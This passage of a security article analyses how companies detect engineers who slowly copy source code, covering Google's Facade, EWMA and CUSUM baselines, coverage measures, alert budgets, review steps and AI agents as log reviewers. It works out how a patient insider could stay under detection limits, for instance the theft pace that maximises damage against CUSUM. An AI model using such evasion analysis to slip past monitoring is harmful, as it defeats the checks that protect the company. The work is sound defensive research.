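An engineer who copies code slowly also has time to influence the model. Google tested the effect by adding the volunteers' attack events to the training data as if they were normal. With up to four copies of each event, reviewers who checked one event in 100,000 could still find some of the attacks. With 256 copies, Facade did worse than chance.

Copying a system by reading 3,000 files once each could affect the model much as repeating one event many times would. No event repeats exactly, but files from one system tend to have the same readers, so their descriptions may be nearly identical. Google can delay this effect by retraining less often, and a year-old model worked almost as well as a new one.

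The thief could also change their own description by arranging meetings with the target team or reviewing its code. Kantchelian and colleagues argue that such requests are visible and would raise questions. Their argument is more convincing for a two-week attack than for a year-long one, because over a year an engineer could volunteer for a joint project and become a real colleague of the people whose code they were copying.

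#### Programs and agents

Facade doesn't cover service accounts or AI agents, because it describes people by their meetings, code reviews and managers. The researchers think the training method could work for programs, but say how to describe them is still an open question. If an agent uses an engineer's credentials, Facade would compare the agent's reads with those of the engineer's colleagues.

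### Theft within one's own job

Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge Facade's main limitation, which is that it can't detect malicious actions that look the same as everyday work. They call it unsuitable for catching an employee who misuses sensitive files directly related to their job, and say Google relies on other defenses for this.

Comparing engineers with their colleagues is unlikely to detect the engineer who copies the 3,000 files of their own system. Teammates use the same files, so each read gets a low score. If a read does score high, the filter may discard it because a colleague made a similar one. The remaining reads fall into a few groups of similar events and add little to the weekly total. A longer observation period wouldn't help, because adding up a year of low scores would mostly identify people who read a lot of their own team's code.

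Linwei Ding's case fits this description at least partly. Google had been running Facade for more than three years when he began copying documents about the systems he worked on. It isn't public whether Facade ever gave him a high score, but it would have been unlikely to if the documents were close enough to his job.

Other peer-based detectors have the same weakness if they judge each access by whether it suits the person's role. Chen and Malin's method would place this engineer in the middle of the right community, and the SharePoint detector would find that a close colleague had already used almost every resource. More accurate peer groups make the problem worse in one respect, because they make it look more normal for anyone who needs a system to read it.

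Comparing how much each engineer opens avoids this problem. Every member of a team may have a good reason to open any one of the system's 3,000 files, but few will need to open all of them in a year.

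## Adding up small deviations over months

An engineer who copies 250 files a month adds a small excess to each month's count of files read. A company can reveal that excess by adding months together, but only if it keeps the estimate of normal reading it had before the copying began.

The calculations below assume, for illustration, that the engineer normally reads 300 new files a month, with a standard deviation of 150. The average is close to what Gates and colleagues found in their repository logs, but the standard deviation is a guess, and real counts probably vary more.

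### Baselines that absorb the copying

In the earlier example, a baseline that averages the previous six months matches a steady copier's monthly count by the seventh month. Adding up the monthly gaps between the count and the baseline doesn't solve the problem, because the total stays at 875 files from then on, however long the copying continues.

Some detectors use an *exponentially weighted moving average* (EWMA), which gives recent months more weight than older ones:

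new baseline = λ × this month's count + (1 − λ) × old baseline

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the baseline adapts. A steady excess of δ files a month produces gaps that add up to δ/λ, so with λ at 0.2, an excess of 250 files a month would produce gaps totaling 1,250 files. A smaller λ would raise that total, but honest engineers whose work had changed would then look unusual for longer.

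*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) describes a design that tracks each user's logins and downloads with an average of this kind. The design also lowers a user's risk score when their activity follows a regular pattern. This probably reduces false alarms from routine exports, but it could also lower the score of an engineer who copies a dozen files every working day.

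Ghantasala and colleagues give an example of a login baseline that covers an even shorter period, 14 days, and they recalculate it on a fixed schedule, such as daily. With that baseline, a steady copier would look normal again after two weeks. Their method also pulls each person's baseline toward the average for the same role, which limits how far a copier can move it. But the pull weakens as the person's own events accumulate, so it would have little effect on an engineer who reads code all day.

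Microsoft's *Create and manage insider risk management policies* describes "cumulative exfiltration detection", a feature Microsoft sells for detecting theft that is spread over time. It compares what a person has sent or copied out over the past 30 days with what is normal for the organization. It can also compare people with peers who use similar SharePoint sites, are near them in the hierarchy or have similar job titles. This would help detect a theft that lasts a few weeks, but if the theft lasts a year, the 30-day total never includes more than one month's excess.

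### Moving the reference period into the past

A fixed reference period from before the copying began keeps the whole excess visible. A *lagged* reference period does the same for a limited time. For example, the company could compare each month with a twelve-month period that ended a year earlier. An engineer who copied for a year would finish before any of the copying entered the reference period.

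Public health agencies looking for outbreaks often leave a short gap between the baseline and the count they are testing, because a slowly growing outbreak raises the baseline, as gradual copying does. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* describes three related methods, C1, C2 and C3. C1 compares the latest count with the seven before it. C2 skips the two counts just before the latest one and uses the seven before those. C3 adds up the amounts by which the C2 scores for the latest three periods exceed 1 standard deviation, so several mildly high counts can together raise an alarm.

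*Syndromic Surveillance Using Veterinary Laboratory Data* uses a longer version, with a 50-day baseline that ends ten days before the day being tested. The system also removes suspected outbreaks from the data before they enter the baseline. This filtering has the same weakness against slow copying as leaving out flagged events.

Lagging the reference by a year means the company needs two years of comparable history for each engineer. If everyone changed teams every three years, only a third of the engineers would have been in their current team for at least two years. For the rest, the reference period would include work from a different job.

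An old reference period also makes honest changes in behavior look like misconduct. *A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* (2026) simulates about a month of activity, with a theft between days 7 and 20 and a shift in honest users' behavior on day 5, 10 or 15, as a merger or system migration might cause. The time to detection stayed within bounds, but false positives increased when the shift came earlier and the detector used outdated expectations for longer. Over a year, such changes would have far more time to occur.

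### When a steady excess stands out

If the baseline stays at 300, the time to detection is simple to calculate. After *n* months, an engineer who copies δ extra files a month has added *n*δ files to the total. Ordinary variation accumulates more slowly because busy and quiet months partly cancel out. If the months are independent and each has standard deviation σ, the *n*-month total has standard deviation σ√*n*.

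Suppose the company investigates when the total is *z* standard deviations above normal. The excess reaches that level when *n*δ = *z*σ√*n*, which gives:

months needed = (*z*σ/δ)²

If *z* is 4 and the totals follow a bell curve, an honest engineer would exceed the limit by chance in about one check out of 32,000. For an excess of 250 files a month, the formula gives (4 × 150 / 250)², or 5.76 months. The copying would stand out after about six months, when the engineer had copied about 1,500 of the 3,000 files.

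When an engineer copies more slowly, the detection delay grows with the square of the slowdown. At 50 files a month, the excess would take twelve years to stand out, but the engineer would have the whole system after five years.

| What the company counts | σ | Extra files counted each month | Months to stand out | Files gone by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All new files | 150 | 250 | 6 | 1,500 |
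| All new files | 150 | 50 | 144 | All 3,000 |
| Only files remote from the engineer's job | 10 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Only files remote from the job, when the target is part of the job | 10 | 0 | Never | All 3,000 |

The last two rows count only files far from the engineer's usual work, measured, for instance, by the directory distances that Gates and colleagues used. This excludes most legitimate reading, so the illustrative σ falls from 150 to 10, and 50 stolen files stand out within the first month. But an engineer who copies the system they work on adds nothing to the count.

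The formula also gives the slowest pace of copying that a company could detect before the theft is complete. By the time the excess is detectable, the engineer has copied *z*²σ²/δ files. With σ at 150, this reaches 3,000 at a pace of 120 files a month, so anyone who copies more slowly will finish before being detected. If the company could halve the noise to 75, the slowest detectable pace would fall to 30 files a month. Separating agents' reads from the engineer's own, or removing changes that affect the whole team, may therefore help more than keeping a few more years of logs.

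#### Errors in the baseline

These results assume that the company knows the engineer's true average, but it has to estimate it from a limited history. If it uses twelve months, the estimate will typically be wrong by about 43 files a month. Random variation partly cancels out over time, but this error is the same every month, so it grows in proportion to the total. With *m* months of history, the formula becomes:

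months needed = *z*²σ² / (δ² − *z*²σ²/*m*)

For the engineer taking 250 files a month, a 24-month reference period raises the detection delay from about six months to eight. A 12-month period raises it to eleven, by which time the engineer has taken about 2,770 files. A six-month period raises it to 144 months. A short reference period can make slow copying practically undetectable even if no copying occurred during that period.

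#### Sums and averages

*Peak + Accumulation* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks spread over long conversations with language models, argues for adding up weak signals instead of averaging them. One of its examples is Splunk Risk-Based Alerting, a commercial product that adds each anomaly to a person's risk score.

An average works as well as a sum if the company tightens its limit as the months accumulate. Over six months, the engineer's average is 550, just above the 545 limit that four standard deviations gives for a six-month average. The average fails if the company keeps using the single-month limit of 900. If a dozen extra files never make a day anomalous, adding up anomalies will miss them.

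### CUSUM

The simple sum also requires the company to know when the copying began. If the company started the sum a year too early, the twelve months before the copying would add noise but no stolen files, and the engineer's excess would take about twelve months to stand out instead of six.

The *cumulative sum* method, or CUSUM, largely solves this by restarting its total whenever the evidence runs out. E. S. Page, a statistician at Cambridge, published it in 1954, and factories use it to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment. *RIDES*, an intrusion-detection system for networks of sensors, applies the same rule to security. For new-file counts, the rule is:

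S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − μ − k)

S_t is the running total after month *t*, and S_{t−1} is the total from the month before. x_t is the engineer's new-file count for the month, and μ is the normal count. The rule subtracts an allowance of *k* files every month so that small honest excesses don't build up. The total starts at zero, and the company raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit, *h*.

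The zero in the formula keeps the total from going negative during quiet months. Without it, an engineer who read very little for a year could push the total far below zero and then copy thousands of files before it returned to zero.

*To Compare Time-Weighted Graphs to Evaluate the Inclination of the Acetabular Component*, a study that uses CUSUM to check the results of hip replacements, gives the usual settings as half a standard deviation for *k* and four to five standard deviations for *h*. These suit an excess of about one standard deviation. In the example, *k* would be 75 files and *h* could be 750. The table applies these settings to invented counts for an engineer who starts copying in month 3.

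| Month | New files | Count minus μ and k | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 410 | 35 | 35 |
| 2 | 250 | −125 | 0 |
| 3 | 610 | 235 | 235 |
| 4 | 430 | 55 | 290 |
| 5 | 700 | 325 | 615 |
| 6 | 480 | 105 | 720 |
| 7 | 560 | 185 | 905 (alarm) |

No single month is three standard deviations above normal, but the total passes 750 in the fifth month of copying, when 1,250 files have been copied. *Machine Learning for Detecting Data Exfiltration* (2020) notes that one group of detectors can't find long-term theft because analyzing long windows of data takes too much computing power. CUSUM needs very little storage because it keeps only one number per person from month to month.

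#### Choosing k and h

The allowance, *k*, determines the slowest copying that CUSUM can reliably detect. If *k* is 75 and an engineer's excess is 50 files a month, the total falls by 25 a month on average and keeps returning to zero. Only an unusual run of busy months would raise an alarm. The standard advice is to set *k* to half the excess the company wants to detect, or 25 files here. Normal variation in honest engineers' access then builds up more easily, so the company has to raise *h* to avoid extra false alarms.

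*Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) explains the tradeoff between detection delay and false alarms when setting the alarm threshold, *h*. Lowering *h* detects copying sooner but flags more honest engineers.

CUSUM also has a mathematical guarantee, cited in *Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations* (2016), which applies the method to the diversion of nuclear material. If the company knows exactly how the counts behave before and after the change, no other method with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter worst-case average delay. A security team might learn the honest behavior from its logs, but it won't know how fast a thief copies, so it can't choose the best *k*. It could run several versions at once, one for fast copying and one for slow, but each would add false alarms.

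#### What the slow copier gains

A thief who knows about CUSUM can respond by copying more slowly. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, analyze such an opponent mathematically. They use exact formulas for an idealized process that the detector observes continuously:

average time between false alarms = (2/*r*²)(e^*b* − *b* − 1)

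average detection delay = (2/*r*²)(e^−*b* + *b* − 1)

For file counts, *r* is the monthly excess divided by the standard deviation (δ/σ). The limit *b* has the same role as *h*, but it is a limit on strength of evidence instead of on files. The company uses the first formula to find the *b* that gives an acceptable false-alarm rate, then puts that value into the second formula to get the delay.

The table shows the results of these formulas for the example, with CUSUM tuned to each copying speed. The allowed false alarm rate is one per honest engineer every 1,000 months, or about one a month in a company with 1,000 engineers.

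| Extra files a month | Average months to an alarm | Files gone by then |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 4.5 | 1,120 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 |
| 50 | 56 | 2,810 |
| 25 | 139 | All 3,000 |

The delays are shorter than those from the simple sum, largely because this company accepts more false alarms. They are also optimistic, since they hold only if the company guessed the thief's copying speed correctly. Even so, an engineer who copies 50 files a month takes, on average, two and a half times as many files before an alarm as one who copies 250 a month.

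Ramtin and colleagues define the damage as the rate of theft multiplied by the detection delay. They prove that a thief does the most damage by stealing at a rate proportional to 1/√γ, where γ is the average time between false alarms. The damage then grows in proportion to √γ. If a company makes false alarms a hundred times rarer, a thief who adjusts perfectly can take about ten times as much.

In the example, the most damaging speed is roughly 15 files a month. At that pace, copying 3,000 files would take almost 17 years, and by then the company would probably have rewritten the system. Most thieves also want the code by a certain date, perhaps for a new job, so few could copy that slowly.

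### Months that are not independent

All these delays are accurate only if each month's reading is unrelated to the next month's, which is rarely true for engineers. A project that requires reading a lot of unfamiliar code usually lasts several months, so high counts occur in consecutive months. Deviations caused by legitimate work then add up instead of canceling out.

Suppose that, on average, half of each month's deviation carries over to the next. The standard deviation of a six-month total is then about 560 files, compared with 370 for independent months. A company that keeps the limit it calculated for independent months would flag about one honest engineer in 220 at each six-month check instead of one in 32,000. If it corrects the limit, it needs about 16 months to detect the theft of 250 files a month, and the engineer has finished by then.

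*The CHEWMA Chart*, a paper on monitoring the air around museum pieces and other cultural heritage, warns that CUSUM and EWMA are particularly sensitive to this problem. One remedy it describes is to predict each value from the earlier ones and monitor the prediction errors. This controls false alarms, but it doesn't remove the delay in detection. In the example, the prediction would include half of the previous month's excess, so from the second month on, only 125 of the 250 stolen files would count as unexpected.

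A permanent change in an engineer's work is harder to handle, because no statistical correction can separate it from theft. If an honest engineer's new project requires 250 more new files every month, that engineer's total passes the limit in six months, just as the thief's does. Peer comparisons and staff records can account for some of these changes, and the company could restart the total when someone moves to another team. But a restart erases the accumulated evidence, so the company should keep the old total and review it before starting a new one.

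#### Very busy months

File counts are also skewed, with a few months far above the rest. An honest engineer who reads 3,000 new files in one month would add 2,625 to the CUSUM total and trigger an alarm at once. If the following months were ordinary, the total would take about two years to fall below 750 again.

With the usual settings, skewed data can also cause fewer false alarms than intended, which usually means slower detection. *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009) tested a conventional CUSUM designed to give one false alarm every 200 observations on average. With right-skewed data, which have occasional very high values, the actual interval was much longer. The paper's alternative sets the limits by repeatedly resampling the real data, and its intervals stayed close to 200.

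To detect gradual copying, a company could also cap how much any one month adds to the total, for example at 250 files. Three very busy months in a row would then bring the total only to the limit of 750, while a copier's more moderate excess would count almost in full. The cap would hide sudden thefts, so the company would need a separate rule to detect them.

### Two recent detectors for weak signals

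Researchers have also used neural networks to find insiders whose activity is only occasionally suspicious. Two studies from 2026 report good results on CERT's synthetic logs, which simulate the logins, emails, web visits and file use of an invented company. Both are relevant to detecting slow copying, but neither tests a method that adds up evidence over months.

#### Pooling the most extreme days

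Most entries in an activity log are zeros, so a network trained to reproduce normal logs can score well by predicting inactivity. In *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data*, Beadles and Cain (2026) therefore split each period into two tables, one that records whether each kind of activity occurred in a given hour and one that records how much. They train the network to reconstruct both tables from normal periods and use its errors as the anomaly score, since the errors are larger when the activity is unfamiliar.

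To find longer attacks, Beadles and Cain grouped daily scores into six-day sequences and rated each sequence by its two highest days. They measured the results by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes how precision changes as the detector finds more of the attacks. A perfect detector scores 1. This method scored 0.84, compared with 0.77 using the three highest days and about 0.13 for random guessing.

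Pooling the top two days works because the attacks were concentrated in a few days. The scenario-by-scenario results for this test cover two kinds of attack, with median lengths of 6.0 and 1.4 days. In a short attack, one or two days can stand out sharply, and including the other days would only dilute them. Gradual copying spreads the evidence evenly, as some invented daily scores illustrate:

| Activity | Six daily scores | Average of top two | Total |
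|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 2, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Short attack | 0, 0, 5, 4, 0, 0 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Slow copying | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 6 |

The top-two method ranks the slow copier below the honest engineer. Adding up all the days correctly ranks the copier higher, although one slightly busier week for the honest engineer would reverse the order.

The same data include two kinds of longer attack, with median lengths of 55 and 75 days, but Beadles and Cain scored these window by window. With four-day windows, the area under the curve was 0.91. This measures how well the network recognized a window that overlapped an attack, not how soon the evidence against a person would have crossed a limit. Malicious windows were also unusually common in the test because it included every window from the attacks but only a fifth of the normal ones.

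One result is mildly encouraging for detecting slow theft. When the researchers mixed in normal activity from other users, the score for short attacks fell from 0.75 to 0.57, while the score for long ones stayed near 0.83. Long attacks leave evidence in many windows, so losing some of it matters less.

The setup was easier than a company's situation, though, because it relied on the dates of the attacks, which a company doesn't know. The network learned from the insiders' own normal activity before and after each attack, with a week's gap on either side. To combine the two kinds of error, Beadles and Cain also chose the weights that did best on the test data, which tends to make results look better than they would on new data.

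#### Recent against longer-term frequency

MV-Gate is a neural network that looks for changes in how often a person does something. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MV-Gate*, argue that newer detectors concentrate on the order and type of events and lose this information. They calculate a frequency score for each kind of activity:

frequency score = (recent rate − longer-term rate) / longer-term rate

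For example, if someone has done something three times in the last 3 days and ten times in the last 30, the daily rates are 1 and about 0.33. The score is about 2, meaning the recent rate is about three times the longer-term one. MV-Gate combines this score with the time since the activity last occurred, and gives more weight to more unusual events.

Kong and colleagues tested the network on simulated thefts of intellectual property by departing employees, and it had 93% recall and 99% precision on the newer of two CERT datasets. According to Beadles and Cain's summary of that dataset, these thefts lasted a median of 55 days, which is closer to gradual accumulation than the thefts in most tests. On the older dataset, removing the frequency score reduced recall from 93% to 89%. The network learned from labeled examples of theft, and few companies have many of these.

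MV-Gate's frequency score covers only a short period, by default comparing the last day with the last seven. An engineer who goes from 14 new files a day to 26 would get a score of about 0.65 after the first day of copying and zero after a week, because the longer-term rate would by then include only copying days. Kong and colleagues also tried comparing 15 days with 30, which did slightly worse because it smoothed out sudden changes. A version for slow copying could compare the last three months with the year before them, but they didn't test periods that long.

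*PathMarker* (Wan, Li and Sun, 2019) used differences between short-term and long-term downloading to find insiders who run crawlers, programs that copy a website page by page. This resembles code theft because the insider has permission to view each page. Unlike a crawler, which has to fetch many pages, a patient engineer can copy at the pace of ordinary reading.

### Coverage of one system

None of these methods works well for detecting an engineer who slowly copies the system they work on. The alternative is to ignore speed and measure coverage, the share of the system's files the engineer has obtained so far.

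An engineer who copies 50 files a month takes longer to cover the whole repository than one who copies 250, but their cumulative coverage never falls back to normal. Honest colleagues' coverage usually levels off because they return to the parts they need. A thief who wants a complete copy has to collect files that nobody on the team normally opens, such as old configuration files and tools for rare failures.

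The company could therefore calculate coverage twice, once for the whole system and once for its least-read files. The table gives invented figures for a system of 3,000 files, in which the least-read third is 1,000 files. Everyone except the maintainer has been on the team for a year.

| Person | Coverage of all files | Coverage of the least-read third |
|---|---|---|
| Typical teammate | 30% | 4% |
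| Heaviest honest reader | 55% | 15% |
| Long-serving maintainer | 85% | 60% |
| Engineer copying 50 extra files a month | 50% | 31% |
| Engineer copying 250 extra files a month | 100% | 100% |

The faster copier stands out in both columns. The slower one has lower overall coverage than the heaviest honest reader but twice that person's share of the least-read files. On either measure, the company would flag the maintainer before the slower copier, so it should compare people with similar roles and time on the system.

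Nobody appears to have published a test of coverage on repository logs. The closest published work is on machine learning models, which a customer can sometimes copy by sending many questions and training a new model on the answers. *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (2017) proposes a monitor that trains its own small model on each customer's questions and answers. The monitor estimates what percentage of the original model's information the small model captures, and warns the owner when that percentage passes a limit. The estimate depends on everything the customer has learned so far, however slowly they asked.

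The same paper considers customers who work together, by searching for the group whose combined questions reveal the most. Source code needs a similar check, because two engineers who each copy half a system would each have about 50% coverage. But a company with 1,000 engineers has 499,500 possible pairs, and two honest teammates with different duties may together have read most of a system. Combined coverage would mainly be useful when the company already has some reason to suspect a pair.

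#### Where coverage fails

Measuring coverage requires a record of access to individual files, so it doesn't help with a repository that everyone on the team clones. If a product is split across many repositories, the company can count repositories instead.

The result also depends on which files are counted as part of the system. A thief can leave out tests, documentation and old versions, and a working copy may need only 60% of the files. Coverage should therefore be measured against the files needed to build and run the product, which the build system can list. Shared libraries need a separate list, since people across the company read them for other work.

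Old copies also make coverage harder to interpret, because a maintainer may have opened nearly every file over eight years, but many of those versions are now too old to run together. Counting only versions from the last year or two would reduce the maintainer's coverage without reducing that of someone who copied the system over the past twelve months. A company worried about slower theft would need a longer window.

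Coding agents may be the biggest difficulty, because a few broad searches by an agent could add most of the system to an engineer's record. If a team's agents routinely do this, honest engineers will soon have coverage close to 100%, and their records will look the same as a thief's.

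## Setting the alert threshold and reviewing what it flags

A monthly file count, a Facade score and a coverage figure all need a threshold, the value above which someone investigates. Researchers often choose thresholds that give good error rates in a test, but a security team has to start from its *alert budget*, the number of cases its reviewers can investigate in a given time, because unread alerts have no effect.

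### From the budget to the threshold

If a team can investigate 20 cases a month in a company with 2,000 engineers, it should set the threshold at a score that about 1% of the engineers exceed each month. The team can use the past year's scores to find the value that would have produced about 20 alerts a month. This works with any scoring method, whether or not the scores follow a bell curve.

The same 20 reviews are much more effective in a small company. The table assumes that every engineer reads an average of 300 new files a month, with a standard deviation of 150, as in the earlier calculations, and that one of them copies an extra 250 a month.

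| Engineers | Share the team can review each month | Limit on new files | Chance that the copier exceeds it in a given month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10% | 492 | 65% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 649 | 25% |
| 100,000 | 0.02% | 831 | 3% |

Because real counts are skewed, the limits would have to be higher and the copier's chances would be lower, particularly in the largest company.

Kantchelian and colleagues give a similar calculation for single events. If a company logs 10 million events a day, a false positive rate of 0.1% produces 10,000 alerts a day. They accept low recall to avoid this, partly because one correct alert can start an investigation that finds the rest of the attack. By the same reasoning, a single alert in any of twelve months would be enough to detect gradual copying if the reviewer looks at the whole year and not just the month that caused the alert.

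Instead of setting a threshold, a team can review a fixed number of the highest scores each month, much as Google does with its ten daily audits. This keeps the workload constant, but the team can miss a copier when many other engineers also have an unusual month. If a reorganization gives 100 honest engineers very high scores, a copier who would have ranked 15th could rank 115th. A fixed threshold would still flag the copier, but the team would have about 120 alerts to review.

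### Why most alerts concern innocent people

In the harder test by Gates and colleagues, the best detector found about 80% of medium-sized thefts with a false positive rate of 2.5%. If one of 2,000 engineers is a thief, those rates give:

innocent people flagged = 1,999 × 0.025 ≈ 50

thieves flagged = 1 × 0.8 = 0.8

precision = 0.8 / (50 + 0.8) ≈ 1.6%

About 63 of every 64 people the system flags are innocent. The table repeats the calculation for a smaller and a larger company. It gives precision first assuming exactly one thief in each company, then assuming one thief per 2,000 engineers.

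| Engineers | Innocent people flagged each period | Precision with one thief | Precision with one thief per 2,000 engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5 | 14% | 1.6% |
| 2,000 | 50 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 100,000 | 2,500 | 0.03% | 1.6% |

The small company's much higher precision of 14% is misleading, because at that rate of theft only one such company in ten would have a thief. Company size determines how much work the alerts cause, but precision depends on how common theft is. Nobody knows the real rate, and if one engineer in 20,000 steals code, precision falls to 0.16%.

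By the same formula, lowering the false positive rate would improve precision more than raising recall. Halving the false positive rate would increase precision from 1.6% to about 3%, while raising recall from 80% to 100% would increase it only to 2%.

All of these figures describe sudden theft. In the bell-curve example, a limit of about 594 new files a month flags 2.5% of honest engineers. Someone copying 250 extra files a month would exceed it in 38% of months, and someone copying 50 would exceed it in 5%. Precision would be about 0.8% for the faster copier and 0.1% for the slower one.

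#### Checking every month or every year

If each monthly check produces 50 false alerts, that adds up to 600 a year. If each month's result were independent of the others, the system would flag about 26% of honest engineers, or 520 people, at least once a year. In practice the number would be smaller, because the system would flag some engineers repeatedly.

Checking yearly totals produces fewer false alerts than checking monthly ones. An extra 250 files a month add up to 3,000 over a year, while an honest engineer's yearly total has a standard deviation of only about 520. A yearly check with the same 2.5% false-alert rate would almost certainly flag the copier, along with 50 innocent people. Twelve monthly checks would flag the copier four or five times and produce 600 false alerts. However, the engineer may have copied the whole system by the time of the yearly check.

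Once a quarter, the team could instead check each engineer's total for the past twelve months. That would cause about 200 false alerts a year, many of them about the same people. A copier who had started six months earlier would have about an 80% chance of exceeding the limit. As before, this assumes that the company knows the engineer's normal average and that each month's total is independent of the others.

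#### Reviewing the same person again

Repeated alerts can use up most of the monthly review budget. If 15 of the 20 cases concern the same build and security engineers, only five reviews are left for everyone else. Exempting people for six months after reviewers clear them would reduce reviews of those 15 engineers from 180 a year to 30.

When Kantchelian and colleagues removed Google's rule against auditing anyone twice within a week, Facade found fewer of the volunteer attackers at every budget they tested. But with some of the simpler ways of scoring people, reviewers happened to audit an attacker before the attack began, and the rule then prevented them from auditing that person again for a week.

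A long exemption is more dangerous when the copying is slow. An engineer who copies 250 files a month has 500 when a reviewer clears them after two months, and 2,000 six months later. It would be safer to exempt only the reading that the engineer has explained. If a reviewer accepts that an engineer is reading certain directories for a migration, the system can ignore that engineer's reads of those directories until the migration ends. It should also reopen the case if the engineer's coverage of any sensitive system rises by ten percentage points after the review. In a system of 3,000 files, that is 300 files, so the copier would be flagged again in the second month after the review.

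### Adding a second signal

A company can also raise precision by investigating unusual reading only when something else is suspicious. The invented figures below apply to the company with 2,000 engineers and one thief.

| Condition added to unusual reading | Innocent people flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 80% | 1.6% |
| No ticket explains the reads, which is true of the thief and a fifth of innocent cases | 10 | 80% | 7% |
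| Large upload that month, by half of thieves and 1% of flagged innocent people | 0.5 | 40% | 44% |
| Large upload that month, by half of thieves and 10% of flagged innocent people | 5 | 40% | 7% |
| Resignation, for a whole year's 200 leavers including the thief | 5 | 80% | 14% |

The two upload rows differ because unusual reading and large uploads may be related. An engineer preparing a release, for example, may both read more code and upload more files. If 1% of all engineers make a large upload in a typical month, the rate may therefore be higher among those with unusual reading. Precision is 44% if the rate is 1% for both groups, but falls to 7% if it is higher for engineers with unusual reading.

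The resignation row has the same precision as the row for the company of 200 because both assume one thief among 200 people. The CERT figures on departures support looking at people who resign, but this row excludes thieves who stay.

A missing ticket is weak evidence of copying, since engineers often read code out of curiosity or to answer a colleague's question. Someone copying the system they work on can also easily avoid this flag, because they usually have a ticket open for it.

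To detect gradual copying, the company has to compare signals from different months. A rule that requires unusual reading and an upload in the same week would miss someone like Linwei Ding, who prosecutors say collected documents for about half a year before his main series of uploads began. Requiring both signals also lowers recall, so it may be better to use the second signal to decide which cases to review first.

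### What counts as a true positive

Some companies report much higher precision than these calculations suggest. Lei He's 2019 talk, *User Profile Based Anomaly Detection*, described a detector that Microsoft used on the staff who ran the Office 365 data centers. The team set the threshold to give about five alerts a week. In the month before the talk, 16 of 18 alerts were "true positives", a precision of 89%.

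The talk presents the detector as a defense against malicious insiders, but it lists no theft among its types of true positive, which are security tests, emergencies or audits, breaches of operating procedure, poor practice, and one-off experiments. Microsoft counted an alert as correct if the activity was abnormal, even if harmless. The company also simulated at least one attack a day on the service to test its defenses, and these simulations may account for some of the 16.

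The 89% therefore measures how often the detector correctly recognized unusual behavior, and a team could achieve it without ever catching a thief. The figure also has no bearing on gradual copying, because the detector compared each person's last six hours of logins, commands and access requests with that person's history and didn't cover source code.

Alerts about poor practice can still be useful, because an engineer who downloads an entire system to read one file creates a copy that somebody else could steal. But a company should record theft, authorized tests, poor practice and unexplained activity as separate outcomes. Otherwise it can't calculate precision for theft or tell its staff honestly what the monitoring finds.

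Microsoft's adjustments are more relevant to source code. Microsoft required a minimum amount of activity before scoring new team members, used a team profile for people who had moved, and removed activity generated by software. It also gave little weight to the reasons people typed when they requested access, which anyone can make up.

### Working through an alert

A reviewer should first check for automated activity, because it is quick to check and explains many alerts. Session labels and token records, where the company has them, indicate whether a person, a script or an agent made the requests. If a test job read 4,000 files under an engineer's name and none of the contents reached the engineer, the reviewer can close the case. If the engineer's coding agent read the files, the engineer may still have obtained them, so the review continues.

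The reviewer then checks tickets, the on-call schedule and the engineer's own code changes for a task or incident that explains the reads. The explanation has to match the files as well as the dates. A billing fault, for example, might explain only 40 of the 250 extra files.

A review for gradual copying should cover everything the engineer has obtained from the system over the past year or two. The reviewer can then check whether those files are enough to make a working copy, and whether they include the rarely read files that few tickets require.

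If the reads are still unexplained, the reviewer can ask the owner of the code, who may know about an informal project that has no ticket. The reviewer can usually ask about the files without naming the engineer, for example, "Would someone working on invoices need the deployment scripts?" If the flagged engineer is the owner, or the team is so small that the question would identify the engineer, the reviewer should ask someone on a neighboring team.

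The reviewer doesn't need to decide who else should know until then. The company's lawyers and a designated person in human resources can approve more intrusive steps, such as searching upload records or examining a laptop. They should also order the logs preserved. The engineer's manager shouldn't automatically hear about the case, because managers can hold an unproven suspicion against someone at the next promotion, and sometimes the engineer was looking into the manager's conduct.

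#### When to ask the engineer

Microsoft's reviewers began by emailing the person named in the alert. This works well when someone has stolen an account, because the owner can say the activity wasn't theirs, but badly when the owner is the thief. Google's investigator, for example, accepted Ding's signed statement and closed the case.

A reasonable compromise is to preserve the logs and check for past uploads before contacting the engineer, but always hear the engineer's explanation before disciplining them. Many honest reasons for reading code, such as helping a colleague over lunch, leave no record.

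Microsoft used false positives to improve its model. If reviewers believe a slow copier's excuse and label the case a false positive, this kind of feedback could train the detector to ignore the copying. The team should keep cleared reads in the engineer's record of files obtained, even if it stops sending alerts about them.

### AI agents as reviewers

AI agents can search logs and tickets much faster than people, which could increase the alert budget. In the company with 2,000 engineers, raising the budget from 20 to 40 reviews a month would lower the limit from 649 new files to 608. The copier's chance of exceeding it in a given month would rise from 25% to 35%.

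*LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents investigate by simulating two companies and adding attacks based on 74 scenarios to their logs. The smaller company had more than 300 employees and about 600,000 logged events. Each agent received a brief alert, sometimes with little more than an employee's email address, and could search logs of logins, emails, files and network traffic before writing a report. The simulation also included innocent activity that looked suspicious, such as late-night work and bulk file operations.

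The main tests compared five ways of organizing an agent, all using OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The agents' reports contained 82% to 88% of the correct indicators, such as the attackers' internet addresses and domains. Of the indicators they listed, 61% to 72% were correct. With other models, that share ranged from 40% to 85%. Tripling the amount of suspicious but innocent activity made little difference for the one type of agent tested this way.

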